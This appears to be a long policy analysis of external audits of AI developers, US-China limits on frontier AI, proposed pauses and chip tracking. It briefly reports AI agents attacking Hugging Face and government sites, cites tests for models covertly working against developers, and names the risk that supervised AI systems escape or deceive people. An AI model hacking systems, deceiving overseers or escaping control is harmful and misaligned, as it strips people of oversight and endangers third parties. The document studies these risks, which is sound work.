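An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with ongoing access to its models and records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an outsider with an employee's access can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. An outsider who sees only the finished model can test it for known dangers but will struggle to find what the company overlooked. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

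Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space at the company and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

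METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Without this right, readers of METR's report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic might not have known how much evidence the company had removed.

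Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. That article, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe the limits.

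| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to debug them and improve alignment | Terms vague; writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
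| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. (Mother Jones is the harshest critic of the scheme, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

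In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible. He says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the company's commitments under the accord. Both judgments seem right, and together they show that the accord requires little.

### What legislation adds

Since August 2026 the AI Act has given the European Commission much stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

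The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The EU Act's penalties are stricter than the standard it sets for developers. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A code of practice from 2025 adds detail, but companies still define much of what counts as an acceptable risk. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little from an evaluation. The duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may be exempt until release.

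American states have tried to supply parts of a system for outside checking. Under Illinois's SB 315, annual audits begin in 2028, so an audit will no longer depend on a scandal or a chief executive's goodwill. But if the faster forecasts are right, AI systems will have taken over much of AI research before the first audit.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but certifiers competing for clients might become lenient, and their certificates would then protect careless companies in court. The original version of AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and given people a way to report misconduct.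 The bill would be most useful alongside a law that requires audits, like Illinois's.

| Scheme | What a developer has to do | Does best on | Does worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor, if it keeps its word | Deadlines within months | Standard, publication and consequence |
| Anthropic's top tier | Keep to its own agreement with METR | Access and publication | Standard and consequence |
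| OpenAI's first phase | Keep to four separate agreements | Expertise of the assessors | Access to staff; consequence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual audits from 2028 | Regular checks that do not depend on goodwill | Nothing before 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Nothing, but certification brings a legal defence | Reward for taking part | Independence of competing certifiers |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Nothing, because the duties fall on auditors | Independence of the assessor | No audit unless another law requires one |
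| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce risks, and admit the Commission's evaluators | Access and consequence | Publication; models not yet on the market |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows what can happen when auditors depend on the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen failed to expose. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord also relies on a board committee, but it doesn't ban consulting or create a body to inspect auditors.

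Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from the accreditation she recommends. Her criticism of the text is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the four points.

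She also says that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is assessing. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises that concern, since Goodfire will help debug the models it analyses. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Accenture's position at Anthropic is also awkward, because Accenture helps clients deploy AI and so has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to judge how much shared business amounts to dependence. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer if the developer can decline to invite it back.

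The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

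The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A similar arrangement for AI would be simple to design. The large developers would pay into a fund, much as they will for New York's new AI office, and a public body would assign the evaluators. The difficulty would be finding enough qualified people who had not recently worked for the developers.

### What an audit can find

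Repeating the measurements worked in Gujarat because a second auditor could take readings from the same chimney, whereas model safety has no agreed unit of measurement. Financial auditors also have accounting rules to check a company's books against, and even they judge only whether the accounts are fair, not whether the business is sound. An AI auditor can likewise confirm that a company ran its tests and reported them honestly, which is useful, but nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. A certificate that appears to do so could cause harm by reassuring people too much.

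An auditor's findings also depend on what it can examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access: "black-box" (sending questions to a model and reading its answers), "white-box" (studying its internal workings) and "outside-the-box" (seeing the code, data and documents behind it). They argue that black-box testing can miss failures that the other two would reveal. In its October proposal to developers, METR likewise asked for the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

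Time also limits outside checks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the analysis by these agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

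Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's team at Anthropic is also far too small. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he responds to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners by pointing out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

A small team of outside evaluators can detect common bad practices but is likely to miss rare incidents. Suppose the evaluators can read 2% of a company's records, chosen at random. If a bad practice shows up in 100 records, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). If a serious incident shows up in only one record, they have a 2% chance of seeing it. To find rare incidents, they need staff to tell them where to look, which is the best argument for letting evaluators talk to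 any employee. These figures mean little if the company chooses the records.

Finally, an audit can find a problem that nobody outside the company hears about. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the evaluator could still publish its overall conclusion, the scope of its work and whether the company fixed the problems. Governments can be secretive as well. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its own framework for reviewing frontier models, and says Congress needs to see it before writing rules.

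### Self-regulation or federal law

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that it is faster. The companies signed the accord in September and the first deadlines fall in December, whereas Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Companies also know their systems best, and Trump says the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. Nobody yet knows which kind of evaluation works, so it may be better to let developers try several than to write the wrong one into law. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

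The point about experimenting is sound, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already producing useful comparisons. The argument from complexity is weaker. If METR's staff can work inside Anthropic, outsiders can examine frontier models when they get enough access. The advantage of speed lasts only as long as the companies want to continue. A developer can withdraw from a voluntary scheme when it falls behind or when an evaluator is about to publish something embarrassing, which is when outsiders most need the scheme to continue.

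Advocates of federal law want duties that a company can't drop. A statute could cover firms that never signed the accord, require the same access at every firm and penalize violations. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The accord says that turning its measures into law may make sense.

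Opponents reply that Congress would be legislating without a standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson says technological progress has made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and a statute could become outdated as quickly. Officials who can decide which models are acceptable might also favour companies they like. Congress could avoid much of this by first settling who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and what they must publish, and letting an expert agency update the technical tests. Sarbanes-Oxley took a similar approach when it regulated auditors without telling companies how to run their businesses.

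In the meantime, courts can impose consequences on developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an invited evaluator could not demand. But it usually comes after the harm, may take years and can end in a private settlement.

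Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so a federal statute is unlikely soon. Companies would like a single national rule, but a federal law that repeated the accord's four points and overrode Illinois's audits would leave developers with less outside checking than they face now.

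## Negotiating limits between rival governments

A US law would not apply to a model that a Chinese company trains in China and keeps for itself. Limits on the most capable systems therefore depend on some understanding between the US and Chinese governments, and either government might gain by cheating while the other complied. The options range from an emergency phone line to a halt in frontier development. The table lists them from least to most demanding, and its entries are inferences.

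| Agreement | What both sides gain | What they fear | What they must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A quick way to ask whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate | A rival that lies, or learns what its target can detect | That something went wrong, perhaps before anyone knows why |
| Exchange of testing methods | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Tests that double as instructions | Which dangers they can measure, and so which they can't |
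| Mutual transparency | Less need to plan for the worst | Spying, theft and a target list | Where their largest data centres are and roughly what they do |
| Bans on particular uses | Fewer chances for a machine's mistake to start a war | Cheating that nobody notices | How their armed forces make decisions |
| Training limits | A brake on more dangerous models, while present ones stay in use | For the US, losing its lead; for China, staying behind for good | Chips, training runs and some research |
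| Verified pause | Time for safety research without losing ground | A secret advance that comes to light too late | Nearly everything about frontier development |

An incident channel requires very little trust between rival governments. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. If they had broken into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the break-in. A phone call from Washington might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed what it was told.

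Governments can easily promise to ban particular uses, but compliance is hard to check. An inspector in a command centre could see that an officer approves each strike, but not whether the officer thinks about it first. Transparency would help with most of the other agreements, but a list of data centres, like a chip registry, could also guide an attack. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

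### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. As of 19 November, the two governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

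China's account of the September talks was more general. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media were still using "artificial intelligence" in November.

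Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their Shenzhen meeting the day before, to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the understanding. The first is that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

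VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

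The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions no military agreement. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the rules Washington issued on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced chips, and quotes a Chinese trade expert who wants the United States to address such "negative factors". Beijing may have accepted the understanding privately, but on this evidence it has not publicly committed to more than a general principle.

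At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, where he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle AI, though he also called for care with its "bad elements". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for safety cooperation. Taken literally, Trump's words would rule out even a training limit negotiated with China alone, but not an incident channel. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

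### An immediate halt

Two research groups have designed agreements that go far beyond anything under discussion in Miami. The stricter one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

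The agreement would prohibit training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and DeepSeek used about four times the agreement's limit to train its R1 model. Developers could not repeat past training runs that exceeded the limit, though people could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

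The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, better training methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. At the threefold yearly gain they cite, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. They think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Self-driving cars and other narrow uses of AI would stay legal.

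The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to join, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, ends the American lead, risks leaking secrets and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk no other industry would tolerate. They do not fully defend their claim that developers are failing to make superintelligence safe. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is far below 10% has much less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

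### A pause in 2035

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, details Plan A, the verified slowdown by the United States and China. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the mechanism. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips (the project thinks they could find 98.5%) and move them into data centres that the other country can audit. Companies continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.

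During the pause, the two countries use AI systems that are about as good as the best human researchers to work out how to align more powerful ones. Nobody has to trust these systems fully, because they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Many people who like the rest of the plan may reject this step. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

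| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stops | At once, below today's frontier | In 2035, at the level of top human experts |
| Research | Bans on work that advances general AI | Open to the other side and the public |
| Who works on alignment | Mostly people | Mostly supervised AI systems |
| Length of the halt | Possibly decades | About five years |
| Main risk | The agreement collapses before researchers succeed | The supervised systems escape or deceive people |

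The choice between them depends largely on whether AI at the level of top experts can do trustworthy safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on such AI "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it. Alexander replies that delay is also dangerous, since international agreements fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted only about two years. He also worries about the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss, though the project calculates that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them.

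China has a plausible reason to sign an agreement, since it shares some of the worries about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead, so it would need to be much more worried about AI than it is today to sign. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the plan's authors, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Semafor reports that people who want faster progress reject the premise that superintelligence would be so dangerous.

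Other critics find Plan A too lenient. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that open research will produce a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which no audit of large data centres could stop. The project replied that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if both governments knew the method, because either could use it covertly. The project also describes a longer halt, Plan S, and concedes it might be better.

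### How an agreement should end

Governments will hesitate to sign a limit if they can't see how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None includes a test that would end the treaty once its purpose was achieved. They mainly set out what happens when a country wants to leave early.

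Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement, for example by raising a limit on training compute, from terminating it. He expects several gradual increases. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by whether they track the real danger, leave countries enough freedom, are easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance.

| How the limit ends | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
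| By consent of all parties | Easy to verify | One country can block the end after the danger has passed |
| On a fixed date | Easy to verify, with many precedents | Developers prepare to race as soon as it expires |
| When a country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Makes signing less risky | Others may dispute the reason, as with North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
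| When an expert council says AI is safe enough | Tracks the danger most closely | Governments may disagree with the council |

Finke recommends a limit that would hold for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up when the period starts, would decide what must be true before development can safely continue. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

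This combination is probably more realistic than asking governments to define safety in advance, but they would have to sign before knowing the conditions for release. A government that distrusted the new organisation might assume the limits would end on the fixed date and prepare for that. MIRI's conditions include a consensus that alignment methods work and a field with a record of success. These relate more directly to the danger, but two rivals could argue for years about whether they had been met.

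### How long a pause could hold

A pause may break down well before its planned end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts alone, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The MIRI team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up sooner, about six months into an American pause.

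If both countries halt, the gap in capability stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips and that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

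Gan then asks when cheating pays. In his example, each country values a successful agreement at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2. If the other side catches the cheat in time, the two countries race. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%. Inspectors who would expose a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, with w months to do it, succeed with probability 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. To reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. The less time they have, the more intensively they must monitor.

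In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither would accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by the unrounded figure gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a country that cheated could catch up faster than that, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which the two countries would no longer cooperate voluntarily.

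| Version of the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
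| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a successful agreement safer. Gan cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

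Gan's estimates in months rest on illustrative inputs. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and fitted the model to them. He says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, although in his own scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. A 32% chance of detection might deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it would not reassure the other side, because 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed.

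Gan's most important omission is the damage to security if inspectors learn military secrets or help a rival choose targets. The model counts only the resources that inspections use. If that damage grew in proportion to monitoring and doubled its total burden, the agreement would never start. On the other hand, the model treats the growth of compute as given, and an agreement that also limited new chips would slow that growth and give governments more time.

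Plan A's pause would be hard to maintain on this timeline because it lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in the baseline. The plan also raises the ceiling for both countries together, so they would probably begin the pause as near equals, which is when Gan finds agreements hardest to sustain. Negotiators could respond by making inspections stricter each year or by ending the pause earlier.

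### What other states can do

Smaller countries share the risks but have little say in either design. The MIRI draft would let them join the governing council if they had "specific leverage over AI development". Plan A gives them access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth, but almost no vote.

The United Nations gives rival governments a forum. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel could give countries a shared account of the evidence that comes from neither the United States nor China. It cannot make either country comply with a treaty, and both hold vetoes in the Security Council, where disputes over violations may end up.

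More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Governments could accept such lines without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. The main objection is that a broad statement of principle lacks the test and the penalty that a red line needs. The deadline is weeks away, and Bessent's unwritten understanding is about as close as the two leading powers have come to an agreement.

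A coalition of middle powers could apply more pressure, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and others supply equipment and components used to make AI chips. They could make sales conditional on safety rules or offer neutral inspectors whom both rivals might accept. However, many of these countries depend on the United States for defence or trade, and it could retaliate. Withholding equipment would also have little effect on chips already in data centres.

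### Keeping an American lead instead

Many officials would rather win the race than negotiate. Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The strongest argument for this strategy is that it requires no trust. A country far enough ahead can pause to make its systems safe and resume before its rival catches up. It can gain more time by making its research harder to copy and restricting chip exports. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time.

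Gan's illustrative figures partly support the strategy. An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts that to 29%, and a joint 12-month pause cuts it to 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a joint 24-month pause lowers the figure to 7%. But these results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the figures are 99% for a race, 94% for the leader's pause and 79% for a joint 24-month pause.

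The main objection is that the leading country has to stop while it is ahead. A government that has spent years telling its public it must beat China may find that hard, especially if it doesn't know how large its lead is. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Export controls may lengthen that lead, but they also give China a reason to build its own chips, which foreign governments would find harder to track.

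### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an alternative that requires neither trust between rivals nor a lead in AI. They argue that a state will not let a rival gain control over it through AI if it can sabotage the rival's project first. The threatened state could use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then bomb data centres if those attacks failed. Because each side knows this, neither makes an open bid for dominance. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response and build large data centres away from cities.

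Sabotage could also enforce an agreement, and the MIRI draft keeps disruption as a last resort. The threat of sabotage might deter a government that would ignore sanctions, and it has few drawbacks until somebody carries it out.

The main objection is that nobody can tell when to strike. AI improves gradually and a dangerous project can look like an ordinary data centre, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a commercial model if it acts on suspicion. An attack may also only delay the project if copies of the weights survive elsewhere. The threat of attack can undermine other agreements too, because it gives governments good reason to hide their data centres, and inspectors can't verify a limit on chips if some are hidden.

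## Tracking AI chips and verifying how they are used

An agreement to limit AI development needs something that inspectors can count. AI progress depends on data, algorithms and compute. Chips, which provide the compute, are the easiest to count because each one is a physical object in a single place, whereas people can copy data and memorize algorithms.

Advanced chips also come from very few companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists three suppliers of the design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) and a handful of manufacturers, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC. A developer that loses its supply can't easily find another because, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), manufacturing is starting to limit how fast AI computing can grow. Large data centres are also easy to notice because they use so much power. A cluster of 100,000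 Nvidia H100s, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, which means that the country made each model as it claims and that the model passes the agreed tests. They must also confirm that the country has declared all its computing, by accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones.

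Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Research can use far fewer chips, so a ban on research is harder to verify. They add that inspectors can prove that a model stayed below a limit, but this does not prove that the limit was low enough to be safe.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would cover every AI chip above a certain performance level. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without anyone's cooperation by having its intelligence agencies look for data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. It could later compare its list with a Chinese one, and inspectors would use any differences to decide where to look.

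Comparing the registry with supply records can reveal missing chips. Suppose factories made 100,000 chips last year, the registry lists 96,000 of them and owners can show that they scrapped another 1,000. Then 3,000 are missing. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. The method is much weaker for chips sold before anyone kept such records, and for factories in a country that won't share its production figures.

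To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. Researchers have already built a prototype. The check confirms the chip's region but doesn't reveal who is using it, so it is fairly unintrusive but useless against remote access.

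Satellite images and electricity data can help find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because this method is less robust than the main ones. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to spot, but one with 10,000 is harder because it would draw about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do.

### The chips that nobody finds

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese deal, relies on tracking 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million H100-class chips, a round number for illustration, inspectors would miss 300,000. A frontier training run may take between 10,000 and 100,000. Inspectors would have to find more than 99.5% of chips to miss fewer than 100,000, and more than 99.95% to miss fewer than 10,000. If the world's stock doubled and the percentage tracked stayed the same, the number of missing chips would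 also double.

The danger from those 300,000 chips depends on whether somebody can combine them in a single cluster. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that it achieves 40% of that in training. At that rate, a cluster of all the missing chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, in about ten days. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

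Chips in different buildings can't easily be combined for one training run, because they have to share results constantly and the links between buildings are much slower than the links inside one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. Ordinary devices are much worse. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which not even the Chinese government could arrange in secret.

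Scattered chips are more useful for running a finished model than for training one. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the best open models. Once AI systems can do research by themselves, the missing chips could support a lot of research without being gathered into a cluster. A registry is therefore much more valuable if governments also keep the weights of such systems secure, or act before anyone trains them.

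### Checking what the chips are doing

Training and inference use chips differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and exchange data continuously. A data centre running inference for customers handles many short jobs on small groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with demand. Software can use measurements such as power draw and memory traffic to guess which is happening. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it would for a customer.

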